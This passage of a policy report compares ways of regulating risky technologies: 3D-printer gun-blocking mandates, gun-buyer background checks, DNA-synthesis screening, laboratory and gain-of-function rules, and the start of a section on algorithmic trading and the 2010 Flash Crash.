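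California's bill, AB 2047, also became law in the autumn of 2026, but its main requirement has to wait for ASTM International, a private standards body, to publish a standard that does not yet exist. Existing machines are exempt (Morales, 2026, *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law*). A late version of the bill required the state's justice department to check for a standard every quarter from July 2027 (California Legislature, *AB 2047*). Earlier, stricter drafts would have made the department write the performance standards itself and made it a crime to disable the blocking software. The final bill adds only to the state's Civil Code (LegiScan, 2026, *CA AB2047*), so that crime appears to have been dropped.

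| Measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| New York: crimes for people who use 3D printers to make illegal guns | in force since 25 August 2026 |
| New York: ban on selling printers without blocking technology | enacted, not in force; waits for state rules |
| California: ban on selling printers without blocking technology | enacted, not in force; waits for an ASTM standard |

New York's actor-centred offences took effect within months (New York State Assembly, *New Laws Taking Effect August 2026*, 2026), but the design mandates in both states still depend on technology that nobody has shown to work. Legislators in Washington and Colorado proposed similar mandates (Tom's Hardware, *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill*).

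Everytown, which campaigned for the California bill, cites the discovery of 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns and two printers in an 18-year-old's bedroom in San Jose. The California Police Chiefs Association also supported the bill. A block is most likely to stop a teenager with a shop-bought printer and downloaded files, because he may not have the skill to change the printer's software.

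A 3D printer receives instructions for moving a nozzle and laying down plastic, so software meant to recognise a gun has to reconstruct the shape and compare it with known designs. A user can try to avoid detection by splitting a part into pieces or adding material to cut off later. If the software is adjusted to recognise parts altered in these ways, it will also reject more innocent tubes, springs and brackets. Udinmwen (2026), in *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, raises the same worry about ordinary machine parts. Many hobbyists also install open-source software on their printers, and doing so could remove the block.

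The Electronic Frontier Foundation objects on principle that New York's mandate brings "surveillance and censorship" to every printer (Mir 2026, *Don't Repeat NY's 3D Printing Blunder*). Whether the mandate leads to surveillance depends on how the software is designed. Software that checks files on the printer need not report them to anyone, but software that sends them to a company's server for checking would create a record of what people make at home. New York's definition, which refers to a "software service", seems to allow either design.

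### When design mandates work

A design mandate is most likely to work if a few suppliers control the product, users cannot easily modify it and they have no good substitute. The five cases differ on all of these points:

| Mandate or proposal | Suppliers | Can users get around the control? | Uncontrolled substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | one chip supplier | yes, with Blaze's method | PGP and other encryption software |
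| 1994 interception law | licensed carriers | not in the network itself | encrypted calls and messages |
| Notice to Apple | one company | not on Apple's servers | other encrypted storage |
| New Jersey's smart guns | many gunmakers | probably, with tools and skill | hundreds of millions of ordinary guns |
| Printer blocking | many, including sellers of kits | often, by replacing the software | existing printers and home-built ones |

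Having few suppliers makes a mandate easy to enforce but not necessarily effective. The British government had to deal with only one company, but a careful criminal can still encrypt a file before uploading it. A mandate with many gaps may still be worthwhile if it stops enough careless or impulsive people and causes little trouble for everyone else. That is the best argument for requiring blocking software on cheap printers, and it depends on the rate of false alarms, which nobody has yet measured.

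Syracuse Law Review's *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* predicts that New York and California together could push manufacturers to add blocking software to 3D printers everywhere. Fewer new printers would then be sold without the software, but the millions already sold would keep working without it.

Colour copiers offer a more encouraging precedent. Many will not copy banknotes, and manufacturers added this control largely by agreement with central banks. But central banks design the notes and can print a pattern on them for the copier to detect. People who design guns for home printing have no reason to mark their files, so blocking software has to recognise a gun by its shape.

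## Making sellers check buyers: gun dealers and gene-synthesis firms

Lawmakers can also leave a product's design alone and require its seller to check each buyer before supplying it. This suits products that most people use harmlessly and usually buy from identifiable businesses. American gun dealers have had to check customers against government records since 1994. Companies that make DNA to order began screening voluntarily in the 2000s, and governments are only now starting to require it.

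### Buying a gun from a dealer

Besides licensing gun businesses, the Gun Control Act of 1968 bars nine categories of people from having guns, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Federal Gun Ban Unconstitutional as Applied to Marijuana User* (2026). They include people convicted of a crime that carries more than a year in prison, fugitives, people convicted of domestic violence, and unlawful users of controlled drugs. For the Act's first 25 years, buyers signed a form declaring that they were in none of these categories, and dealers had no federal system for checking.

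The Brady Act of 1993 added the background check. Since November 1998, dealers have used the FBI's National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS). *NICS Reporting Procedures*, published by the gun-control group Giffords, describes the steps. The buyer fills in a form and shows photo identification. The dealer then contacts the FBI or, in some states, a state agency, which searches three databases. One covers wanted people and protection orders, another criminal histories, and the third other disqualifying records, such as those on mental health.

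If nothing matches, the dealer can complete the sale, usually within minutes. If something does match, an examiner investigates and tells the dealer to proceed, refuse or wait. A dealer who has no final answer after three business days may normally sell the gun anyway. The man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston in 2015 got his pistol this way. The FBI later said it should have blocked the sale because he had admitted possessing drugs. For buyers under 21, Congress has since allowed up to ten business days if an initial search finds a possible problem, but that provision expires in 2032.

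According to official figures in *Background Checks for Firearm Transfers, 2021* (Davis, Karberg and colleagues, 2025), federal, state and local agencies received about 22.4 million applications in 2021 and denied 371,000 of them, or 1.7%. Felony convictions, charges and arrests accounted for 46% of the denials with a recorded reason. Between 1994 and 2021 the agencies denied about 4.8 million applications out of 314 million.

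Gun sales have fallen since the pandemic. A trade group counted 14.6 million sale-related background checks in 2025, down from 15.2 million in 2024, according to SGB Online's *NSSF-Adjusted NICS Background Checks Data Reveals Decreases for December, Q4 and 2025*. Giffords reports that the federal background check system (NICS) stopped more than 110,000 prohibited buyers in 2024.

Raw totals are much higher because states also use NICS to issue gun permits and to recheck people who already hold them. The Shooting Wire's *NSSF-Adjusted NICS Background Checks for August 2026* (2026) gives a raw count of 1.92 million checks for that month, of which only 1.12 million related to sales. The often-quoted total of more than 500 million checks since 1998 (Congressional Research Service, 2025) is therefore a poor guide to the number of guns sold.

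The number of denials is also a poor measure of how well the checks work. Some prohibited people never try a dealer because they expect a refusal, so the figures miss them. Others are refused and then find a gun elsewhere. Few people who are refused face an investigation. In 2021 ATF's field offices investigated 15,000 denials referred by the FBI, about a tenth of all the FBI's denials that year.

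The easiest alternative to buying from a licensed dealer is a private sale. People who only occasionally sell guns need no federal licence, and the Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control* (2019) explains that they can sell to residents of their own state without running a check. They commit a crime if they sell to someone they know, or have good reason to believe, is prohibited from having a gun, but federal law doesn't require them to find out. In 2022 Congress widened the licensing requirement to cover people who sell guns predominantly to earn a profit, and many states require checks on private sales. Opponents of a national requirement for such checks argue that it would be costly and ineffective.

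### Marijuana users and the Second Amendment

Sellers screen buyers by category, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court's *United States v. Hemani* (2026) cast doubt on one of those categories. Ali Hemani told federal agents that he used marijuana about every other day and handed over a gun he kept at home. The government prosecuted him for possessing a gun as an unlawful drug user, an offence that carries up to 15 years in prison. It did not argue that he was an addict or that his drug use had ever made him dangerous.

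All nine justices agreed that the prosecution violated the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms. The government had compared the ban to old laws against "habitual drunkards". Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in the main opinion that those laws applied to people whose drinking left them unable to manage their own affairs, and that the authorities usually had to hold a hearing first. The modern ban applies automatically, whatever the drug or the amount.

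The ruling is narrow and leaves open whether the government can disarm addicts, people who are intoxicated, or drug users it can show to be dangerous. It also does not address the ban on people convicted of felonies, the largest group of refused buyers. Drug use or addiction accounted for about 7% of denials with a recorded reason in 2021.

The reasoning still poses a problem for dealer checks. A database search that takes a few minutes can find a drug conviction or a failed drug test, but it cannot establish whether the buyer is dangerous. The checks will therefore be inadequate if courts start to require evidence that a particular buyer is dangerous before a dealer refuses the sale.

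### Permits to purchase in Connecticut and Missouri

Some states make gun buyers get a permit before going to a seller. The police or another agency can then take longer to check the buyer, and the state can also require a permit for private sales.

In 2021 state agencies refused 4.4% of applications for gun purchase permits and 1.7% of those for instant checks at the point of sale. But Illinois alone accounted for about three quarters of the permit refusals in Davis and colleagues' figures. Without Illinois, the permit rate is also 1.7%, so the figures don't show that permit checks are generally stricter. If permits prevent more violence, the reason may be the effort and delay they involve, or their coverage of private sales.

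The best-known evidence comes from two states that changed their laws in opposite directions. Since October 1995, Connecticut has required handgun buyers to get a permit, for which they must apply in person, pass a background check and take at least eight hours of safety training. Missouri had required a permit from the local sheriff since 1921 but repealed the requirement in August 2007.

In 2015 Kara Rudolph and colleagues compared Connecticut with a weighted mixture of other states whose earlier gun homicide rates had followed a similar path. Over the law's first ten years, Connecticut's gun homicide rate was about 40% lower than the mixture's. Homicides by other means did not fall similarly, which suggests the difference was not just a general decline in violence.

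In a 2014 study, Daniel Webster and colleagues compared the change in Missouri's homicides with changes in other states, adjusting for factors such as poverty, policing and other gun laws. Using death certificates up to 2010, they estimated that the repeal raised the gun homicide rate by roughly a quarter. Police data up to 2012 showed an increase of about 16%. Again, homicides by other means did not change in the same way. In a separate 2015 study, Cassandra Crifasi and colleagues estimated that gun suicides fell by 15% in Connecticut after the law and rose by 16% in Missouri after the repeal.

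Critics of the Connecticut study objected that Rhode Island made up most of the synthetic state, so an unusual rise in killings there would look like a success in Connecticut. They also questioned why the study stopped in 2005. Alexander McCourt and colleagues partly answered that second objection in 2020 with data up to 2017. They estimated that gun homicides in Connecticut fell by 28%, which is less than the earlier estimate but still large. Their estimate for Missouri rose to 47%, but the later years include a surge in killings after the 2014 unrest in Ferguson, and that surge may have had nothing to do with permits.

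McCourt and colleagues also found no fall in gun homicides after Maryland and Pennsylvania extended background checks to private handgun sales without adding a permit, which is some evidence that the permit itself matters. But Connecticut introduced its training requirement at the same time and raised the minimum age for buying a handgun from 18 to 21, so the studies cannot isolate the effect of the permit. Each state also changed its law only once, and largely the same group of researchers, centred on Johns Hopkins University, carried out all four studies.

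RAND's reviewers have been cautious for similar reasons. In 2020 they found "moderate" evidence that dealer background checks reduce gun homicides, a grade above the "limited" rating they later gave the evidence on magazine bans and mass shootings. They did not rate the evidence for licensing as highly. That evidence is promising, but it comes from far fewer changes in the law than the evidence for dealer checks.

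### Checking the customer and the DNA

A gene-synthesis firm makes DNA or RNA, known together as nucleic acids, from a sequence of letters that a customer sends. Most orders are for ordinary research, but a few sequences could help someone make a dangerous virus or toxin. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how private groups began developing screening software in the following years, before the government had issued any guidance. In 2006 a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without properly vetting the buyer.

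Firms that screen orders use software to compare the ordered sequence with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, and their staff verify the customer's identity and intended use. If a university laboratory orders the gene that makes jellyfish glow, the software finds no match and the firm can fill the order. If a vaccine laboratory orders part of a gene from a regulated virus, the software flags the order, and staff confirm that the laboratory exists and has a good reason to work on that virus. The firm should refuse the same order from a customer with no institution and no plausible purpose, and may report it to the authorities.

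The rule thus combines an artefact-centred check on the sequence with an actor-centred check on the buyer. Gun dealers have less need for the first kind, because federal law bars a prohibited buyer from owning a hunting rifle as well as a pistol, so the dealer does not have to judge how dangerous a particular gun is. A synthesis firm has to consider the sequence and the buyer together, because DNA that is routine for a laboratory to order can be alarming if the buyer is a stranger working in a garage.

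### From voluntary screening to a condition of funding

The US government published voluntary guidance for synthesis firms in 2010. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that by 2024 the major firms commonly screened orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently. In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) set more detailed standards. The government planned to enforce them by requiring scientists with federal life-science funding to buy only from firms that followed the framework.

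The requirements were due to begin in two stages. From April 2025, firms would compare each stretch of 200 nucleotides with sequences from regulated organisms and toxins, and verify customers who placed flagged orders. From October 2026, the length would drop to 50 nucleotides and firms would also look for other sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Firms could choose their own screening software, according to guidance from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

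On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, with stronger enforcement. The order also aimed to extend screening beyond federally funded work. An estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the federal health department's emergency preparedness office, told researchers to wait for the new version. It came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline.

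The new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening is still enforced through federal funding. Researchers who receive federal life-science money will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from "Adherent Suppliers". According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, these suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a service verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

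Independent verification is the main improvement on the 2024 framework, which relied on firms to report their own compliance. But few of the new requirements apply yet. The government is phasing them in and plans to have the whole policy in force in October 2027.

| Place | Rule on screening orders | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federally funded buyers | must use suppliers that screen | adopted, but not fully in force until October 2027 |
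| United States, other buyers | no general federal requirement | bills before both houses of Congress |
| United Kingdom | guidance for suppliers and customers since October 2024 | voluntary |
| European Union | proposed duty on everyone who sells or makes synthetic nucleic acids there | adoption expected in 2027 |

The EU proposal is the strictest of these, because it would apply whoever the customer was. Governments would audit suppliers according to risk and could fine them up to 5% of their annual worldwide revenue. The British guidance covers much the same checks but has no comparable penalties.

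Export controls already give firms a legal reason to screen orders. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* says that firms in more than 50 countries need to identify controlled sequences so they can get a licence before exporting them. In most places these controls are the main means of enforcement, but they penalise firms only for unlicensed exports, so a firm that carelessly fills a domestic order may break no law.

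### Which sellers have to check

American gun law applies directly to sellers. Any of the more than 60,000 licensed dealers who skips a required check breaks the law, whoever the buyer is. Gene synthesis is a smaller industry, which should make it easier to supervise, but the new American policy affects suppliers only through their customers. A firm that sells only to private companies can ignore it without losing business.

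Many firms with mixed customers will probably screen everyone, since running one system is simpler than running two. American buyers also account for roughly 30% to 40% of worldwide purchases, so foreign firms have a reason to follow American standards. Large Chinese suppliers such as BGI already belong to an industry group whose members promise to screen. Even so, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a goal of more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers by 2030, so they do not expect complete coverage soon.

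Unusually, large parts of the gene-synthesis industry want compulsory rules, because screening costs money and firms that screen have to compete with firms that don't. In June 2026, scientists, security experts and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

Under the funding rule, the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Universities need that list to comply, but it will also reveal which firms lack approval. Monrad and colleagues want policies to keep it hard for a malicious buyer to tell which suppliers might let an order through. Requiring every supplier to screen orders would largely remove this conflict.

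### What the checkers can find out

Background checks on gun buyers rely on government records, but Congress cannot force states to supply theirs, and many state records are incomplete. In a 2020 survey that Giffords cites, only 23 states reported having final outcomes on file for at least 80% of their felony charges. Without an outcome, an examiner cannot tell whether an arrest led to a conviction. Federal agencies have also failed to send records. In 2017 a former airman killed more than two dozen people at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, after buying guns from dealers. The Air Force had never told the FBI about his domestic violence conviction.

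Synthesis firms can't check customers the way gun dealers do, because no government keeps a database of people who may not buy DNA. Someone who orders a dangerous sequence must instead show a legitimate purpose, whereas a gun buyer passes unless the search finds a disqualifying record. The synthesis test is more cautious, but it relies more on the judgement of a company that wants the sale.

The sequence check is more consistent, although it depends on knowing which sequences are dangerous. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) describes how AI protein design exposed gaps in these checks and how providers updated their tools in response. Under the new policy, NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and test the screening services, so officials can update the check without a new statute. But NIST's work depends on funding it may not get, according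 to Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, cited in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on coverage in *Science*.

The two systems also differ in what investigators can learn afterwards. When a gun buyer passes the check, the government has to destroy its record within 24 hours. Dealers keep the purchase forms, but Congress forbids ATF to combine them in a central database. DNA suppliers will have to keep their records for eight years, and screening services will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities. Gun owners' fear of a national register explains much of this difference, and DNA buyers have raised no comparable objection.

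### Supply that bypasses the seller

In a survey published in 2017, 22% of American gun owners said they had got their latest gun without a background check. Even if every dealer checked buyers perfectly, people could still privately buy or steal some of the hundreds of millions of guns that Americans already own, which last for decades. People can also make guns at home without going through a dealer.

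Synthetic DNA has no second-hand market of that size. The nearest equivalent to a home-made gun is DNA from a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that lets a laboratory make its own. The new American policy imposes a design mandate on these machines like the one New York has adopted for 3D printers. A synthesiser from an approved supplier must run only jobs that a verified screening service has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This should be easier to carry out than the printer mandate, because screening services can already compare DNA sequences and most buyers are laboratories with a reputation or a grant to protect.

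However, the rule applies only to new machines. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told *Science* that many existing ones could still be misused. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins. Gronvall also pointed out that scientists can alter DNA without having it made from scratch. Screening orders does not address those methods or dangerous organisms already in a freezer. Governments try to control such organisms by registering the laboratories that hold them.

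## Conditions on laboratories: from Asilomar to gain-of-function research

The American government registers laboratories that hold dangerous organisms and also attaches safety conditions to research grants. The grant conditions came first, and scientists themselves asked for limits.

### Asilomar and the NIH Guidelines

In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, and ten colleagues publicly asked other scientists to put off some experiments with recombinant DNA. They worried that bacteria carrying foreign genes might infect people and spread. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the postponed work could go ahead if the precautions matched the risk.

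The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of biomedical research, turned that principle into detailed Guidelines in June 1976. The Guidelines ranked experiments largely by the source of the DNA. Primate DNA, for example, ranked as riskier than plant DNA because it was more likely to carry a virus that infects humans. The ranking determined the physical containment, on four levels from ordinary good practice to a sealed facility. It also determined the biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. NIH banned a few kinds of experiment altogether and required each institution to set up a committee to review its researchers' work.

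Evidence soon suggested that NIH had been too cautious. In 1977 specialists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* most researchers used could not easily become an epidemic germ. NIH's first major relaxation took effect in January 1979, and by 1982 most experiments were exempt or needed only low containment. NIH could move quickly because it could change its own grant conditions without a new statute. Researchers also put up little resistance, since each change made their work easier.

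The NIH Guidelines did not bind privately funded work because NIH had power only over research it funded. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, several of which would have applied to everyone. Many scientists lobbied against the bills as fears about the research faded, and none passed. Most companies said they would follow the Guidelines voluntarily. A few places went further, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, which in 1977 made the Guidelines compulsory for every laboratory in the city.

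NIH now wants to replace the Guidelines. Whether they apply still depends on the technique used, so they cover work with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA but can miss an experiment on an unmodified pathogen. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a policy for all biomedical laboratory research with biohazards, including natural pathogens and toxins, with less paperwork for low-risk projects. It would cover all such research at any institution that receives NIH money, including projects NIH does not fund. A company without NIH funding would still be exempt, as in 1976. NIH stopped taking comments on 19 October 2026 and has not yet adopted the policy.

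### The Select Agent Program

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio laboratory technician with links to white supremacists, ordered and received three vials of plague bacteria by mail from a culture collection, which supplies microbes to researchers. No federal law stopped him from owning the bacteria, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over how he had ordered them.

Congress responded in 1996 by telling the health department to list the most dangerous organisms and toxins and regulate their transfer. A laboratory that already held a listed organism and never shipped it did not have to register. In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax, which killed five people and made 17 others ill. Congress then barred certain people from possessing the listed organisms and toxins, and in 2002 it required anyone who possessed them to register.

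Under the resulting Select Agent Program, the agent a laboratory handles triggers the rules, and the duties fall on the laboratory and its staff. A university that wants to study Ebola virus, for instance, must tell the government which agents it will hold, who will have access, and where and how they will work. Officials inspect the site before issuing a certificate, which usually lasts up to three years. The FBI checks the records of each person who will have access, and this clearance lasts three years. The university needs permission before transferring the virus to another laboratory and must report any theft, loss or release immediately. These duties apply regardless of who funds the work, and about a sixth of registered institutions are commercial.

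The latest annual figures from the Federal Select Agent Program are for 2024:

| Measure | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered institutions | 230 |
| People approved for access | 8,902 |
| People the program barred after FBI checks | 18 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Reported thefts | 0 |
| Reported losses | 9 |
| Reported releases | 273 |

A "release" includes any exposure of a worker, as well as any escape from primary containment, such as a safety cabinet. None of the 273 releases made anyone ill. The program also reports that since it began in 2003, work in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among laboratory workers and no known illness among the public. This is a good safety record, but it does not measure how many accidents the rules prevented, and it depends on laboratories noticing and reporting their mistakes.

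The record is weaker evidence about deliberate misuse. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who worked with anthrax as part of his job, had sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He kept his access for several years after the new checks began, and died in 2008 before any trial. A search of official records can exclude someone like Harris more easily than a trusted insider. The government has since added ongoing suitability checks for people who work with the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1. About half the registered institutions hold at least one Tier 1 agent.

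### From the 2014 pause to the 2026 ban

Registration controls who may hold a dangerous organism, while separate policies cover research that might create a more dangerous one. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait. Most of it is harmless, but a small part is controversial because it could make pathogens spread more easily or cause worse disease.

U.S. federal officials first wrote rules for gain-of-function research after two teams reported in 2011 that they had made bird flu more transmissible between mammals. A 2012 policy required extra review if a project used one of 15 listed agents and might produce one of seven effects, such as resistance to treatment or a wider range of hosts. A companion policy in 2014 gave research institutions their own review duties.

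In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the government paused funding for a narrower group of projects. According to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the pause applied to work that scientists expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. It ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing proposals before funding them. The framework applied to projects in which researchers expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and it did not name specific viruses. Very few projects went through the review.

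The Biden administration combined the two approaches in a May 2024 policy. One category paired a longer list of agents with a set of worrying effects. The other covered any work that researchers could reasonably expect to give a pathogen pandemic potential. Institutions were due to start following the policy on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed the order that also dealt with gene synthesis. In it, he gave officials 120 days to replace the policy and told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. According to a University of Maine notice, NIH said it would end support for such work in "countries of concern" or where foreign oversight was inadequate, and suspend the rest.

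The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement policy on 20 July, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for research on any biological agent if the work seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of seven outcomes and could have serious consequences for society. If a project only might meet that definition, a new independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. The policy also bans funding for life-science research in countries of concern, or by listed institutions and individuals abroad.

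| Policy | List of pathogens | Expected result | Institution or place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | more transmissible or more harmful | any with federal funding |
| 2017 framework | none | an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic | any with health department funding |
| 2024 policy | for one of two categories | several listed effects, or pandemic potential | any with federal life-science funding |
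| May 2025 order | none | seven outcomes with serious consequences | any with federal funding; stricter abroad |
| July 2026 policy | none | seven outcomes with serious consequences | any with federal life-science funding; bans for some foreign ones |

The seven outcomes are much the same as the seven effects in the 2012 policy. The main changes are that the new policy drops the list of 15 agents and that a project meeting the definition now faces a ban instead of a review. Under the 2012 policy, the list meant that most microbiologists did not have to worry about how broadly officials might read the seven effects. The new policy defines a biological agent to include any microbe that can harm a living thing or spoil food, so only the test of serious consequences now narrows the policy's scope.

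All five measures depend on federal money. Institutions that receive it must now report their privately funded work of this kind each year, but institutions that receive no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. The government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all such research. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* sets out options for Congress, including independent federal review and a ban, but the bills it cites for both also concern federally funded research.

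### Organisms that no list names

A list suits a rule about possession because a laboratory manager can check it against the contents of a freezer, and a prosecutor can prove that someone held a listed organism without registering. But a list may not cover a new pathogen until officials add it, and they can be slow to do so. The law requires a review at least every two years, but the USDA opened the docket for its latest changes in 2019 and they took effect on 16 January 2025, according to the Federal Register (2024).

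Those changes removed three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and people. At the end of 2024, these were the agents that laboratories most often registered with the program's human-health division. Many laboratories had therefore spent years following security rules for organisms that officials later decided did not need them.

Officials can list some new organisms in advance. The select agent list includes the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus, which was extinct until scientists rebuilt it. It also includes any virus made by deliberately adding certain genetic material from the original SARS virus to the virus that causes COVID-19, which is not itself listed. The second entry describes a way of making a virus, much like the process triggers for crops, and it works only because officials could foresee that combination.

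Suppose a laboratory plans to build a virus from parts of several unlisted viruses. The select agent rules probably do not cover it, however dangerous the result. The 2026 policy covers it if scientists can foresee a serious danger and the laboratory has federal funding. An outcome-based trigger suits research proposals better than a list because the organism does not exist yet. Its weakness is that it depends on predicting the result, and the researcher who wants the grant makes the first prediction.

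The policy partly addresses this problem. The independent body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers declare that their work is not covered. If an experiment unexpectedly appears to meet the definition of banned research, the researcher must stop and report it within 24 hours. The policy also names one case in advance, mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules. Naming a few clear cases within a general test gives researchers some of the certainty of a list without limiting the rule to those cases.

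The policy does not ban purely computational work, including using software to design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. It applies once somebody proposes to make the organism. This approach avoids restricting much harmless modelling, but it relies on controls on DNA orders and laboratories to stop a dangerous design from becoming an organism. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that an interagency group will monitor the use of AI in biology.

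### Vagueness and burden

Even some scientists who want tighter rules dislike the wording of the 2026 policy, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks it could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gronvall, the Johns Hopkins biosecurity researcher, believes the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. Their comments appear in 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute.

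The policy's text supports the complaint about vagueness. It never defines "substantial risk", even though a project with a "substantial risk" of a forbidden outcome is ineligible for funding, while one that "could potentially" produce such an outcome can go to review. It describes some research as unacceptable "in any circumstance", yet under a footnote to the ban, officials should weigh the medical benefits. GAO had already asked the health department in 2023 to adopt standard terms for identifying risky proposals, but the department had not done so by December 2025.

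The suspensions of 2025 suggest that a broad reading can halt research that poses little risk of an epidemic. 虎嗅网 reports that the government paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Research on drug resistance could easily fall under the seven outcomes, whether or not it could start an epidemic.

The rules apply to institutions as well as researchers. Every institution with federal life-science funding has 180 days to set up a review committee of at least five experts, appoint a contact person and introduce annual training. Researchers and institutions face the same penalties as under the gene-synthesis policy, and a researcher can be penalised just for failing to recognise and report banned work. A cautious university therefore has good reason to discourage any project that might be banned.

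Officials reply on ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* page that one clear standard replaces several complex and subjective policies. Researchers now have fewer documents to consult, but that does not make the remaining one clear. A better reply is that the policy excludes results that experts consider technically possible but highly unlikely, and does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. The review body also aims to make ordinary decisions within 90 days and urgent ones within 30.

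Martonicz (2026), in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, reports that infectious disease experts also object that the ban will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology says in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research. GAO found broad agreement that the riskiest experiments could cause a pandemic through an accident or deliberate release, but no such agreement on how far they had led directly to vaccines or treatments. Its review relied on interviews with eight experts and a small body of literature, mostly commentaries, so it cannot establish how much medical benefit would be lost under a ban.

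Carrie Wolinetz, a former head of science policy at NIH, defended the earlier system in Senate testimony. Wolinetz (2024) acknowledged that officials had written each policy in reaction to the threat perceived at the time, but argued that each had taken years of consultation and that together they were probably the world's most rigorous oversight of pathogen research. The 2026 policy leaves much of its detail to guidance from the funding agencies. One passage sets a deadline of 120 days for that guidance, and another sets 180. The shorter deadline passed on 17 November. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* page of regulatory changes still advised institutions to watch for the guidance, and the projects that NIH had flagged remained on hold.

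## Duties on firms that run the technology: algorithmic trading

Financial regulators require firms to test trading software before using it, just as most conditions on laboratories take effect before an experiment begins. Because the software can go wrong in seconds, firms must also limit and monitor it while it runs. These duties fall on the deployer, the firm that sends orders to the market, even if someone else wrote the software.

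### What a trading algorithm does

A trading algorithm is a program that decides at least one detail of an order, such as its timing, price or size. Software that only chooses which exchange receives an order doesn't count, according to guidance from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator (*Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, 2026). ESMA considers professional trading without algorithms an exception today.

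If a pension fund offered a million shares for sale all at once, it would push the price down. Its broker therefore uses an algorithm to split the "parent" order into thousands of small "child" orders spread over the day. Firms also use algorithms to decide what to buy or sell. Market makers, for example, use them to offer to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and to revise both prices many times a second.

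Unlike a trader who mistypes a single order, a faulty trading program can repeat its mistake thousands of times before anyone finds the cause. In 2012 a program at Knight Capital, an American broker, malfunctioned for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Two agencies investigated. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the stock market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, which are contracts to trade something at a set price on a later date. CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page lists the preliminary findings of 18 May and the full report of 30 September. The full report gives this order of events, in New York time:

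| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A mutual fund company's program starts selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-speed trading firms that had bought some of these contracts start selling them again |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-speed firms trade more than 27,000 contracts, but together buy only about 200 more than they sell |
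| 2:45:28 | With the futures price down more than 5% in under five minutes, the exchange's system pauses trading for five seconds, and the price then starts to recover |
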